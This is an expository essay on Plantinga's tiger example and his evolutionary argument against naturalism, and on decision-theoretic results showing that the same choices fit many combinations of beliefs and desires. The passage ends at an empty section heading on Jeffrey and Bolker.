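# Many belief-desire combinations behind the same adaptive behavior

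## Belief, desire and natural selection

A belief-desire explanation accounts for an action by naming something the person believed and something they wanted. An action seldom has only one such explanation, because a different belief combined with a different desire can lead to the same action. In the early 1990s the American philosopher Alvin Plantinga based an argument on this fact. He imagined a prehistoric man, Paul, who runs from a tiger because he wants to pet it and thinks running away is the best way to do so. Paul survives even though his belief is false, and Plantinga concluded that survival is poor evidence of true belief. Anyone who infers beliefs and goals from the behavior of a person, an animal or a trained machine faces a similar problem.

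The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* gives the usual definition of a belief as, roughly, the attitude a person has whenever she takes something to be the case. This sense is broader than the one used in talk of religious or political belief, and it doesn't require reflection or doubt. Someone can believe all day that it is the 21st century, or that there is a mug on her desk, without once thinking about it. What she takes to be the case is the content of the belief, and the belief is true if its content is true.

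A desire is the attitude of wanting something to be so. Desires can be satisfied or frustrated, but they are neither true nor false. Rain can frustrate a person's desire to stay dry, but it can't make the desire false, because wanting to stay dry isn't a belief about the weather.

A belief and a desire lead to action only when they are connected by a means-end belief, which is a belief that doing one thing will bring about another. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett starts from this connection in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*. On his account, a creature that can think will do whatever it expects will get it what it wants.

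Suppose Ana sees a grey sky and picks up her umbrella. She expects rain, wants to stay dry, and believes that an umbrella keeps the rain off. If she believed instead that an umbrella draws rain down on whoever carries it, she would leave it at home. She would also leave it at home if she kept her original beliefs but, after a week of heat, wanted to get soaked. If both the belief and the desire changed in these ways, she would still take the umbrella.

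| What Ana wants | What she believes an umbrella does | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| To stay dry | Keeps the rain off her | Takes it |
| To stay dry | Draws the rain onto her | Leaves it |
| To get wet | Keeps the rain off her | Leaves it |
| To get wet | Draws the rain onto her | Takes it |

A neighbor who watches Ana's front door sees only her behavior, which is the last column of the table. When Ana comes out with the umbrella, the neighbor can rule out two rows but can't tell from that act alone which of the other two is correct. The neighbor will assume that Ana wants to stay dry, and will almost certainly be right, but that assumption comes from what the neighbor already knows about people and umbrellas.

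The bottom row pairs a false belief with an unusual desire, and together they produce the same act that a true belief and an ordinary desire would. Some alternatives instead pair a different true belief with another ordinary desire. For example, Ana might correctly expect the sun to come out and want the umbrella for shade. Plantinga needs pairs like the one in the bottom row because he wants to show that false beliefs can underlie useful behavior. He grants that suspicion, doubt, approval and fear also help to cause what people do, but leaves them aside for simplicity.

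### What natural selection can reach

Adaptive behavior is behavior that raises an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. In *Evolution versus Naturalism* (2010), Plantinga defines the related notion of fitness as a measure of the chances that an organism's genes will be widely represented in the next and later generations.

Natural selection acts on beliefs only through their effects on what the body does. Suppose a mutation changes how part of the nervous system develops, so that an animal bolts a moment sooner at a rustle in the grass. If animals that bolt sooner leave more offspring, the mutation becomes more common. Now suppose two animals have different beliefs but move alike in every circumstance they meet, and their bodies otherwise work equally well. On average they will leave the same number of offspring, so selection will not make either kind more common, however false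 one animal's beliefs are.

Nunley (2005), in *A Defense of Alvin Plantinga's Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, states that natural selection acts on a feature of any sort only insofar as it affects behavior. This is too strong if "behavior" means only movement, because digestion and resistance to disease affect fitness too. Plantinga avoids the problem by using "behavior" broadly enough to include physical functioning.

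A trait can also spread without helping the animal that has it. Chance alone can make a gene more common in a population, which biologists call genetic drift. A brain structure may also spread because the genes behind it produce something else that helps the animal. *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism* (Plantinga, 2000) mentions this possibility alongside direct selection. Neither process gives true beliefs an advantage over false ones.

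The worry predates Plantinga. He quotes the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who wrote in 1987 that the main task of a nervous system is to get the body parts where they should be for the organism to survive. "Truth, whatever that is, definitely takes the hindmost," she added. He also quotes an 1881 letter in which Charles Darwin wondered whether the convictions of a mind descended from the minds of lower animals are at all trustworthy. Plantinga calls his own, more general thesis "Darwin's doubt", though Darwin's own doubt may have been narrower. Fábiková (2021), in *Adaptivity and Truth*, reads the letter as a worry about intuitive metaphysical convictions, and Plantinga notes that others have read it similarly.

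True beliefs may still be very useful. They may be the usual reason behavior is adaptive, and if so, selection for the behavior would indirectly favor them. Fábiková gives the example of the death cap, a poisonous mushroom. Believing that it is deadly is clearly better than believing it is a delicacy. W. V. Quine made a similar point about induction, the habit of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. He wrote that creatures whose inductions are always wrong tend to die before they reproduce.

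The mushroom example assumes a desire as well as a belief. Mistaking a death cap for a delicacy kills a person who likes delicacies, but someone who makes the same mistake and cannot stand rich food would leave the mushroom in the ground. Such lucky aversions are possible, but whether they could be common enough to matter is a much harder question.

### Beliefs and the mechanisms that form them

Animals inherit the capacities to grow eyes, remember, learn and draw conclusions, which philosophers call belief-forming mechanisms or cognitive faculties. These mechanisms produce many individual beliefs, such as a belief about a particular tiger, which are not themselves inherited. An account of how evolution shaped someone's beliefs must therefore mostly explain how it shaped the mechanisms that formed them.

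An individual belief can be true, but reliability is a property of the mechanism that produces beliefs. Plantinga roughly defines a faculty as reliable if the great bulk of the beliefs it produces are true. Elsewhere, in a passage Fábiková quotes, he says that a reliable faculty must produce at least three true beliefs for every false one. A guess can be true although guessing is unreliable, and good eyesight can produce a false belief, as when a straight stick looks bent in water.

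A mechanism that produces mostly true beliefs is not necessarily reliable. Plantinga gives the example of a thermometer stuck on 72 degrees Fahrenheit in a place, perhaps San Diego, where it is nearly always 72 degrees. Nearly every reading is correct, but the thermometer is not reliable, because it would also show 72 in a blizzard. Reliability therefore depends partly on what a mechanism would produce in other circumstances, and Plantinga admits that it is hard to specify which circumstances count.

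The difference between a belief and the mechanism that produces it also matters when estimating probabilities. If a creature has 1,000 independent beliefs, each with a one-half chance of being true, the chance that at least three quarters of them are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸, according to a calculation that Plantinga cites. For a faculty that produces only 100 beliefs, the chance is no more than one in a million. Plantinga applies these figures to the case where a belief's truth makes no difference to whether it is adaptive.

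Assuming independence greatly affects the result. Beliefs from one source tend to be right or wrong together, since a faulty eye can distort thousands of perceptions, while a sound eye can get nearly all of them right. If all 1,000 beliefs were either true together or false together, the chance that at least three quarters were true would be one half, the same as the chance that any one of them was true. Estimating how likely a mechanism is to be reliable therefore requires knowing how the truth of one belief is related to the truth of the others, as well as how likely each belief is to be true.

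A creature can be reliable about some subjects and unreliable about others. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, would therefore replace the claim that human faculties are reliable with a list of claims, one for each subject matter. On evolutionary grounds, they would not be surprised if people were good at practical questions that bear on survival and less good at philosophy, theology and theoretical science. Plantinga accepts the division. He says that even if adaptive behavior made true belief likely, it would do so only for beliefs connected with survival and reproduction, which would generally exclude beliefs about subjects such as Gödel's theorems.

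### Where the tiger case sits in Plantinga's argument

The tiger example is part of Plantinga's evolutionary argument against naturalism, which he first published in 1991 and has restated many times. Let N be naturalism, which he defines as the view that neither God nor any being resembling God exists. Let E be the claim that human cognitive faculties arose in the way contemporary evolutionary theory describes, R the claim that those faculties are reliable, and C the claim that the content of beliefs causes behavior. Plantinga argues that the probability of R given N and E is either low or "inscrutable", meaning that nobody can say what it is. He then argues that a person who accepts N and E, and who sees this, has a reason to doubt every belief her faculties produce, including her belief in N and E. He therefore calls the combination of N and E self-defeating. He does not attack evolutionary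 theory itself, and he sees no similar problem for someone who accepts evolution and believes in God. To estimate the probability of R, he considers separately the cases where C is true and where C is false. The tiger example concerns the probability of R given N, E and C.

In symbols, with the upright bar for "given", the division is:

P(R | N&E) = P(R | N&E&C) × P(C | N&E) + P(R | N&E&not-C) × P(not-C | N&E)

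This is an average of the probability of reliable faculties on each branch, weighted by the probability of that branch. Plantinga calls the idea of an exact calculation laughable, but he tries out some numbers. He gives R a probability of 0.9 if C holds and 0.2 if it does not, and he gives C a probability of 0.3. The result is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.41.

Plantinga has in mind two views on which C would be false. According to epiphenomenalism, beliefs do not cause behavior at all. According to semantic epiphenomenalism, beliefs do cause behavior, but through their physical properties and not through what they are about. Similarly, a heavy dictionary can hold a door open by its weight, even if every definition in it is wrong. If beliefs work like that, Paul could believe anything about the tiger and still run, without needing a strange desire to make up for a strange belief.

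For this reason the tiger case concerns only the branch where C holds. There the content of Paul's beliefs helps to move his legs, as the ordinary view of belief and behavior has it. Plantinga claims that even on this view, adaptive behavior supports true belief much less than people tend to suppose.

He uses the letter C in two slightly different ways. At first it stands for the possibility that beliefs cause behavior and are adaptive, and later for the simpler claim that their content has effects. The later meaning also covers the possibility that content causes behavior and makes the creature worse off, which he considers unlikely enough to leave out of the sum. As Fitelson and Sober summarize it, the 1993 version of the argument had five possibilities, while the later version has four. The example of Paul belonged to the last of the five, on which beliefs cause adaptive behavior.

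Plantinga asks the question about a population of rational creatures much like humans, on a planet much like Earth, whose evolution was unguided. He chooses these creatures because he believes both that human faculties are mostly reliable and that God exists, so he can accept any amount of evidence that people get things right without granting that unguided evolution would have produced the same result. Fábiková accepts the restriction for this reason and holds that critics who appeal to human experience assume the naturalism in dispute, though she notes that some critics make this appeal anyway.

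By Plantinga's own figures, the larger argument doesn't depend very much on the tiger example. He points out in a note that a reader could raise the probability of reliable faculties on C from 0.9 to 1, which amounts to dismissing the worry about odd belief-desire pairs altogether, and the total probability would rise only from 0.41 to 0.44.

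## The tiger case and the argument built on it

Plantinga set out the tiger case in the last chapter of *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) and quoted it at length in a 2010 chapter. A hungry tiger approaches Paul, and fleeing is perhaps the best thing he can do. Plantinga gives four explanations of why Paul might flee, and none of them is that he thinks the tiger will kill him and wants to live.

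| What Paul thinks of the tiger | What he wants | What links the want to running | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely to eat him (false) | A tiger to eat him (unusual) | He will find a better prospect elsewhere (false if this tiger is his best chance) | Runs |
| It is a big, friendly cat (false) | To pet it (ordinary for a cat, unusual for a tiger) | Running away is the best way to pet it (false) | Runs |
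| It is an illusion he keeps having (false) | To keep his weight down (ordinary) | He has resolved to run a mile at top speed whenever he has the illusion (unusual) | Runs |
| Its appearance is the starting signal for a 1600-meter race (false) | To win the race (ordinary) | Running fast is how to win (true) | Runs |

In the first version, Paul's false belief is that the tiger would leave him alone if he stayed. If he only predicted that this tiger wouldn't eat him, he would be right every time he got away.

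Only the first version combines a false belief with an unusual desire. In the others, Paul wants to pet a friendly cat, lose weight or win a race, and these desires are unusual only because he is facing a tiger. Plantinga introduces the case by pointing out that desires, as well as beliefs, cause behavior, which suggests that a strange desire will make up for each false belief. In the petting version, however, a second false belief makes up for the first. Thinking the tiger is friendly and wanting to pet it would get Paul killed if he didn't also have the wrong idea about how to pet things.

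In the weight-loss version, a resolution links seeing the tiger to running. A resolution is neither a belief nor a desire, and it can't be false. Plantinga also doesn't say which way Paul runs in the last two versions. Paul could lose weight or win a race by running straight past the tiger, so the reader has to assume that he runs away from it.

Plantinga says of the first version that Paul's body parts end up in the right place "without involving much by way of true belief". This seems a fair description of Paul's beliefs about what the tiger is or will do. But in all four versions he notices when the animal appears, and to escape he must also have a fairly good idea of where it and the open ground are. Each story therefore gives Paul one or two false beliefs among many that could be true. Plantinga needs a much larger share of false beliefs, since a creature whose beliefs are three-quarters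 true could still count as reliable.

### The argument, premise by premise

The philosopher Stephen Law (2009), in *Plantinga's Belief-Cum-Desire Argument Refuted*, separates this reasoning from the rest of the evolutionary argument and gives it the name in his title. It applies to the branch where naturalism (N), evolution (E) and the causal role of belief content (C) all hold. Its steps are roughly these:

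1. Natural selection acts on behavior, and on beliefs only by way of behavior.
2. If beliefs cause behavior, they do so together with desires.
3. For any adaptive action, many different belief-desire pairs could lead a creature to perform it.
4. In many of those pairs, the belief is false.
5. So, without further knowledge of the creatures, we could hardly rate the probability that their faculties are reliable as high.

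The second premise is the ordinary view of action, and anyone who accepts C will probably accept it too. The tiger case supports the third and fourth premises, but only for one action. The third premise covers every adaptive action, but other examples are easy to make up. For instance, a man might drink from a clean stream because he wants to become invisible and thinks the water will make him so.

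Plantinga concludes that someone who knows only N, E and C is not in a position to call the creatures' faculties probably reliable, though he allows that knowing more about the creatures could change this. He doesn't conclude that their faculties are probably unreliable. For his wider argument, he needs the probability that they are reliable to be either low or inscrutable, so he doesn't have to prove that Paul's kind would have mostly false beliefs.

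Law grants that selection favors behavior rather than beliefs as such, and that many belief-desire pairs containing false beliefs would produce any given adaptive act. But he denies that the argument's conclusion follows, mainly because a species inherits general ways of forming beliefs. He doubts that any fixed set of desires could make an unreliable way of forming beliefs safe across varied situations.

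### Possible, numerous and likely

A reader could take the tiger case to support the claim that odd belief-desire pairs are possible, that they are numerous, or that they are likely. Plantinga's supporters and critics can agree that such pairs are possible and still disagree about whether they are likely.

If a creature could really have the beliefs in the example, then one coherent example is enough to show that odd belief-desire pairs are possible and that adaptive behavior doesn't guarantee true belief. That would refute anyone who thought adaptive behavior logically required true belief. Most of Plantinga's opponents don't need a claim that strong, so they can admit that Paul might run for a silly reason.

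Plantinga relies on how easily examples come to mind to support the claim that odd belief-desire pairs are numerous. He ends his list with "or perhaps" and leaves the reader to continue it. Anyone can produce more by combining a false account of what the tiger is, something for Paul to want, and a belief that running in the presence of such a thing will get him what he wants. Ten false accounts and ten wants already give a hundred combinations, and neither list has an obvious limit.

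But there are also many pairs that contain a true belief. Paul may correctly believe that the tiger will kill him if he stays, and want to survive to see his children again, finish his hut or annoy his brother. Plantinga seems aware that a long list of odd pairs isn't enough, because he says that the real question is what proportion of adaptive beliefs are true. He answers that for every true adaptive belief, one can easily think of a false one that would be adaptive in the same circumstances. If that is right, and a different false belief goes with each true one, there are at least as many false candidates as true ones.

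Odd pairs could still be unlikely even if they far outnumber ordinary ones. There are far more ways to misspell a word than to spell it correctly, but most printed words are spelled correctly because writers don't pick letters at random. To infer the probability of odd pairs from their number, Plantinga needs some reason to think that evolution would produce them about as readily as ordinary pairs.

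Plantinga offered something close to this in an exchange with Fitelson and Sober. They had objected that selection can only act on variants that occur in a population, and that nobody knows which ways of forming beliefs occurred among our ancestors. According to Nunley, who defends the argument, Plantinga replied that he assumes only that faculties producing mostly false beliefs had a chance of entering the competition "not much lower" than that of faculties producing mostly true ones. He doesn't assume that every conceivable variant was available. Nunley says Plantinga also finds it natural to give the two roughly even chances, since whenever a true belief is available to a creature, a false one is too.

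This reply concerns which variants enter the competition. Selection could still remove nearly all the unreliable ones afterwards, and the tiger case is supposed to explain why it wouldn't. Plantinga also has a fallback: if critics refuse to compare such chances at all, they should call the probability inscrutable, which he can also use in his argument. He then doesn't have to show that odd belief-desire pairs are likely, but only as long as nobody has a good reason to think they are rare.

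### What Plantinga concedes

Plantinga acknowledges a problem with this form of the argument. It is easy to see that many different belief-desire pairs could produce one of Paul's actions, but harder to see how most of Paul's beliefs could be false while he keeps behaving adaptively.

Plantinga still thinks that Paul could behave adaptively for a whole life with mostly false beliefs. He suggests that the simplest way to see how is to imagine one mistake that runs through everything Paul believes, such as the idea that all the plants and animals around him are witches. Whether or not this works, it is a different sort of example from the odd pairs of belief and desire in the tiger case. A man who takes the tiger for a dangerous witch needs no unusual desire, because he can run simply to stay alive. Law treats this as a separate argument for the same conclusion, and says that he hasn't refuted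 it.

Plantinga had earlier made a bolder claim in *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), where he wrote that many possible systems of belief and desire would yield "the whole course of my behavior", with most of the beliefs in each system false. If he could establish this, it would supply the step from one act to a lifetime that the tiger case lacks. But he gives no worked example there of strange desires making up for false beliefs over a lifetime. The example just before the claim is again about witches and demons, and it does not change the desires.

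He concludes, both in 2000 and in 2010, that the adaptiveness of our behavior is "at best a third-rate reason" for thinking our beliefs mostly true. In the later text he then treats the probability of reliable faculties on this branch as either inscrutable or about 0.9. An estimate of 0.9 is a little strange after an argument against a high estimate, but he says he is conceding as much as possible to his opponents.

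This concession does little harm to Plantinga's argument because he thinks C is improbable if naturalism is true. Let c be the probability of C, and r the probability of reliable faculties on the tiger branch, where C is true. Plantinga puts the probability of reliable faculties at 0.2 if C is false, so the overall probability is 0.2 + c × (r − 0.2). The table below shows the result for several values. The r = 0.5 column illustrates what might follow if the tiger argument were very successful, and isn't a figure Plantinga gives for this branch.

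| Probability of C | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (Plantinga's estimate) | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

In the top row, the overall probability stays below one half whatever the reader thinks of Paul's case, but in the middle row it depends on that judgment. Plantinga mentions the 0.55 in a note, as an example of how little the result changes when the figures do. Yet he has described the probability he is arguing for as "less than .5, at any rate", and 0.55 is higher than that. With C at 0.5, the total falls below one half only if r is below 0.8, so Plantinga would need the tiger argument, or another argument about the same branch, to show that r is that low.

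The bottom row represents a naturalist who is certain that the content of beliefs helps to cause behavior. She gives zero probability to the branch where it doesn't, so the probability that her faculties are reliable is r. The tiger case therefore matters most to readers who don't share Plantinga's doubts about how content could cause anything in a purely physical creature.

### The case in Plantinga's later writings

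Those doubts about content gradually became central to the argument. A reviewer of *Naturalism Defeated*, the essay collection James Beilby edited in 2002, already said they appeared to be Plantinga's crucial reason for his first premise. Plantinga reasons that a naturalist will usually be a materialist and will think of a belief as a structure of neurons. He finds it easy to see how the electrical and chemical properties of such a structure could move muscles, but very hard to see how its content could.

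Law noticed in 2009 that the tiger argument was missing from Plantinga's latest statement of the case against naturalism, the forthcoming paper "Content and Natural Selection". He suggested that Plantinga might have come to see the tiger argument's failings. The paper appeared in 2011, and a Turkish translation followed as *Naturalizme Karşı Evrimsel Argüman II* (Plantinga, 2023). Its main argument doesn't use the Paul example. Plantinga first argues that, given materialism, content probably has no influence on behavior. He tentatively assigns this view a probability of 0.9, and reliable faculties a probability of 0.2 if it is true. If content does influence behavior, he supposes that reliable faculties are certain. The overall probability of reliable faculties is then 0.2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1, or 0.28.

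By setting that last value at 1, Plantinga concedes, for the sake of the example, everything the tiger case was meant to dispute. This concession explains the tiger case's absence at least as well as a change of mind would. He also cites the 1993 chapter at the start, without a caveat, as one of the places where he has argued that naturalism and evolution are together self-defeating.

The 2010 chapter also counts somewhat against Law's guess. In its first note, Plantinga admits an error in another part of the 1993 text, a "preliminary argument" in which he had confused two probabilities, and thanks Fitelson and Sober for helping him find it. He then quotes all four versions of the tiger case again, with a few cuts, and raises only the problem about covering a whole life. This isn't conclusive, because Plantinga may have written the chapter and the paper in either order. Bailey (2026), in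 *Papers by Alvin Plantinga*, dates the chapter to 2010 and the paper to 2011, but Law had evidently read the paper by June 2009.

In *Where the Conflict Really Lies*, also published in 2011, Plantinga again starts from materialism and asks how a belief's content is related to the neural properties of the structure that constitutes it. In 2010 he had argued that the answer won't help the naturalist. According to reductive materialism, having a certain content is the same thing as having certain neural properties, so content causes behavior because those properties do. But the properties would move the muscles in the same way whether the content was true or false, so he gives each belief about an even chance of being true, and the believer's faculties almost no chance of being reliable.

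Like the tiger case, that argument allows that content causes behavior, but it requires no unusual desires. It is also in some tension with Plantinga's concession of 0.9. If reliable faculties are almost impossible under reductive materialism, then reductive materialism can make up at most about a tenth of the C branch, because otherwise the average probability of reliable faculties across the branch would fall below 0.9. Plantinga doesn't say its share is that small, and he probably meant the 0.9 only as a courtesy.

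In *Latest version EAAN paper*, a draft posted in November 2010, Law imagines a desperately thirsty man whose only water is five miles to the south. Some state of the man's brain, together with his strong desire for water, sends him south. Law argues that this state is probably the true belief that there is water to the south. The argument takes the desire for water for granted, so the problem from the tiger case could still arise. Law expects Plantinga to ask why evolution should have given the man that desire, when a stranger desire and a suitable false belief would also have sent him south.

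## Why choices alone do not fix beliefs and desires

Plantinga invented the odd belief-desire pairs in the tiger case one at a time, and each explains a single act. There are also general methods for turning a person's beliefs and desires into different ones that would lead to exactly the same choices. One changes how likely she thinks various situations are, and another changes what she thinks each act will cause.

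Both recipes use numbers. In decision theory, a state is a way the world might be that doesn't depend on what the agent does. A probability measures how strongly she believes that a state holds, and a utility function measures how much she wants each outcome. The expected utility of an act is an average of its utilities in the different states, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = sum over all states s of P(s) × u(s, a)

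Here P(s) is the probability of state s, and u(s, a) is the utility of doing a in that state. The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

### Changing the odds and the stakes together

Suppose Paul thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the tiger is hungry and a 0.1 probability that it is tame. Fleeing is worth −1 to him either way, because running is tiring. Staying is worth −100 if the tiger is hungry, because it will maul him, and +5 if it is tame, because he can pet it. The expected utility of staying is therefore 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 5 = −89.5, which is lower than −1, so Paul runs.

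A second man, Hugo, reverses Paul's odds and thinks the tiger is probably tame. He cares nine times as much as Paul about what happens if the tiger is hungry, and one ninth as much about what happens if it is tame.

| | Paul | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the tiger is hungry | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability that the tiger is tame | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Utility of fleeing from a hungry tiger | −1 | −9 |
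| Utility of fleeing from a tame tiger | −1 | −0.11 |
| Utility of staying with a hungry tiger | −100 | −900 |
| Utility of staying with a tame tiger | +5 | +0.56 |
| Expected utility of fleeing | −1 | −1 |
| Expected utility of staying | −89.5 | −89.5 |

The same thing works for any number of states and acts. Let Q be any other set of probabilities that gives a positive probability to the same states as P, and define a new utility function:

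u′(s, a) = u(s, a) × P(s) / Q(s)

When an agent multiplies these utilities by Q(s), Q(s) cancels, leaving P(s) × u(s, a). Every act therefore keeps its expected utility, including acts the table leaves out, such as climbing a tree or throwing a spear. Tsakas (2025) writes in *Belief identification by proxy* that even someone who knew all of an agent's preferences among such acts could not tell which probabilities she really had.

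Paul and Hugo can still make the same choice after they learn something new. Suppose the tiger rolls onto its back, and both men think that a tame tiger would do this half the time and a hungry one once in a thousand times. They update by conditionalization, so the new probability of a state is its old probability given what they have just learned. Paul's probability that the tiger is tame rises from 0.1 to about 0.98, and Hugo's from 0.9 to about 0.9998. Staying is now worth 3.14 to Paul and fleeing −1, while staying is worth 0.36 to Hugo and fleeing −0.11, so both men stay.

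Hugo's new scores are Paul's multiplied by about 0.113. In general, when both men learn some evidence E, each of Hugo's scores becomes Paul's score times P(E)/Q(E), the ratio of the probabilities they gave E beforehand. Multiplying every score by the same positive number can't change their order. The proof assumes the two men agree about how likely the evidence is in each state. It doesn't guarantee that a false belief will last, since Paul and Hugo now nearly agree about this tiger.

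Hugo is much less strange than the Paul who wants a tiger to eat him. Hugo would rather escape from a hungry tiger than meet it, and he runs because the bad case horrifies him, even though he thinks it unlikely. Baccelli (2021) points out in *Expected Utility in 3D* that rescaling never changes how an agent ranks outcomes within a state or her attitude to risk there. So if this is the only kind of rescaling allowed, an agent's choices are compatible with almost any beliefs but still constrain her desires a good deal. That helps Plantinga with false beliefs, because Hugo could be nearly certain that every hungry tiger is tame and still run from one. But it doesn't help him with Paul's desire to be eaten, because rescaling utilities can't produce that desire.

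### Swapping the outcomes

To get stranger desires, one can relabel the outcomes. Let T(a) be the outcome that act a really leads to, and let u(x) be the utility an ordinary agent gives to outcome x. A permutation π is a rule that reshuffles the outcomes, so that each one takes the place of exactly one other or stays where it is. The relabeled agent believes that a leads to π(T(a)), and she values outcome x at u(π⁻¹(x)), where π⁻¹ undoes the reshuffling. The value she gives to act a is then:

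u(π⁻¹(π(T(a)))) = u(T(a))

An ordinary agent with correct beliefs gives the act the same value, so the two agents make all the same choices. If an act could lead to several outcomes, the permutation applies to each outcome without changing its probability.

The example of petting the tiger by running away has this form. Suppose there are two outcomes, being far from the tiger and being right next to it, and π swaps them.

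| Act | Where it really leads | Where relabeled Paul thinks it leads | What both Pauls think the act is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run away | Far from the tiger | Up against the tiger | 0 |
| Walk up to it | Up against the tiger | Far from the tiger | −100 |

Relabeled Paul wants to be right next to the tiger, while ordinary Paul wants to be far from it. The calculation works whether or not relabeled Paul also mistakes the tiger for a friendly cat.

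When relabeled Paul stops running and sees that he is alone, he has evidence that running doesn't bring him to tigers. If he corrects that belief but keeps his desire, he will walk up to the next tiger he meets. To prevent this, the relabeling has to cover perception as well. Paul must take himself to be touching a tiger whenever he is alone, and to be alone whenever he is touching one. Then nothing he sees will conflict with his means-end beliefs, though one may well doubt that such a man really has different beliefs from ordinary Paul. Hugo's perceptions don't need relabeling, because he knows where running leads and sees correctly where he ends up.

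### Savage's assumption about utility

The American statistician Leonard Savage published a theorem in 1954 that seems to contradict this. In his framework, an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. If a person's preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms, she chooses as if she were maximizing expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. Many people have taken this as a way to infer beliefs from choices.

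The probabilities are unique only if the same consequence has the same utility in every state. Paul meets this condition, since a tiring run is worth −1 to him whether the tiger is hungry or tame. Hugo doesn't, because the same run is worth −9 to him in one state and −0.11 in the other. Economists call utilities like Hugo's state-dependent.

Two people with opposite beliefs can value the same bets equally. Suppose Paul and Hugo can each choose between a bet that wins a handful of berries if a tiger is hungry and one that wins the same berries if it is tame. Paul thinks the tiger has a 0.9 probability of being hungry and values the berries at 1 in either state, so the first bet is worth 0.9 to him and the second 0.1. Hugo puts the probability at 0.1, but he values the berries at 9 if the tiger is hungry and 1/9 if it is tame. The first bet is therefore worth 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 to him and the second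 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1, the same as for Paul. Anyone who assumes that Hugo values the berries equally in both states will wrongly conclude that he thinks the tiger is probably hungry.

The economist Robert Aumann (1987) raised the problem with Savage in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, using the example of a man whose wife needs a dangerous operation. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, calls the man Mr. Smith and works through four ways he might react to her death. In each version, x dollars are worth x to him if she lives. He gives her survival a probability of two thirds in the second version and one half in the others.

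| How Mr. Smith would react to her death | Utility of x dollars if she dies | What his bets seem to show |
|---|---|---|
| He would become cautious | √x | Different odds at different stakes |
| He would give up worldly goods | −x | An impossible event is likelier than her death |
| Nothing would matter to him | The same for every x | Her death has probability zero |
| He would enjoy everything half as much | x/2 | Her survival is twice as likely as her death |

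In the first two versions, Mr. Smith violates Savage's axioms, so the problem can be detected from his bets. For example, an event might have a probability of one tenth and happen only if his wife survives. With $100 at stake, the cautious Mr. Smith would rather bet on that event than on her death, because 0.1 × 100 is 10 and 0.5 × √100 is 5. With $9 at stake, he would rather bet on her death, because 0.9 is less than 1.5.

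In the last two versions, Mr. Smith satisfies every axiom, and no bet of this kind could reveal that Savage's method gets his beliefs wrong. If he would enjoy everything half as much after her death, a dollar bet on her survival is worth one half to him and a dollar bet on her death is worth one quarter. Savage's method would infer that he puts the odds of her survival at two to one, although he thinks they are even.

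The third version also shows that choices don't determine which states a person considers impossible. Someone who is certain that an event won't happen bets exactly like someone who thinks it may well happen but would find every outcome equally good if it did. A rescaled agent can therefore give a positive probability to states that the original agent considers impossible, as long as the rescaled agent values all outcomes in those states equally.

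Savage answered that the consequences needed a fuller description. Mr. Smith's prize would then be "$50 and she survived", which he can value differently from "$50 and she died". Baccelli objects that Savage's theorem would then require preferences about impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and she survived" even if she dies. He adds that this move rules out state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists routinely assume that what money is worth to people depends on their health. In a passage that Tsakas quotes, Savage himself admitted that the problem was serious and said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

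### Attempts to recover the probabilities

Economists have since proposed several solutions. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that many probabilities fit the same choices once utility can vary with events, and they look to economic theory for a reason to select one. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (1983), Schmeidler, Karni and Vind instead add evidence about what the person would prefer if the states had some hypothetical probability. But they leave the choice of that probability open, and according to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the result may therefore not be unique.

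A related system by Karni and Schmeidler does give a unique answer, at least for states where the person cares what happens. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) describes a version in which the person also ranks lotteries over combinations of a state and a prize. For example, Paul and Hugo could each imagine a coin toss that decides whether the tiger is hungry or tame. Paul wouldn't care whether the berries came with the hungry tiger or the tame one. Hugo would much prefer them with the hungry tiger, because they are worth 81 times as much to him there. Once an observer knows this, she can divide Hugo's utilities out of his bets and find that he thinks the tiger is probably tame.

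The drawback is that nobody can choose by coin toss whether a tiger is hungry. Baccelli accepts this and argues that any complete solution will need preferences that go beyond choices.

Others have hoped to identify beliefs and desires from choices alone by looking at people who can influence the states. How hard someone works to bring a state about may show how much she cares about what happens in it. Baccelli's 2021 paper shows that this isn't enough in general, because the effort may have a drawback that hides its effect. In one of his examples, a gamble pays 49, 25 or 1. A person who values money in proportion to its amount, and assigns these payoffs probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, considers the gamble as good as 25 for certain. So does a person whose utility for this gamble is the square root of the payoff and who assigns the more optimistic probabilities of 12/35, 17/35 and 6/35.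 If both probabilities and utilities can vary from act to act, we can no longer learn much about desires from choices either.

Tsakas offers a cleverer way to use ordinary bets. In his example, a woman's husband is paralyzed, and money will be worth more to her if he recovers, so her bets on his recovery are misleading. He is in a drug trial, and she knows he had an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. She doesn't care which he got, except for its effect on his health. Her bets about the drug are therefore reliable if they pay out only when he recovers, or only when he doesn't.

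Suppose these bets show that her probability that he received the drug is 2/3 if he recovers and 2/5 if he stays paralyzed. Her overall probability that he received the drug is 1/2, so her probability that he recovers must be 3/8, because 3/8 × 2/3 + 5/8 × 2/5 = 1/2. She therefore gives him a 1/4 chance of recovery on the placebo and a 1/2 chance on the drug.

The method still needs assumptions that her choices can't confirm. She must be indifferent to the treatment itself, and she must believe that the chances were even. Tsakas acknowledges that he is replacing a hard-to-defend assumption with one that is easier to defend. The same method could distinguish Paul from Hugo, who agreed about how often tame tigers and hungry tigers roll over. Overall, Paul gave this tiger about a 5% chance of rolling over and Hugo about 45%, so an observer who knew either man's figure from another source could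 work out the rest.

### Jeffrey and Bolker

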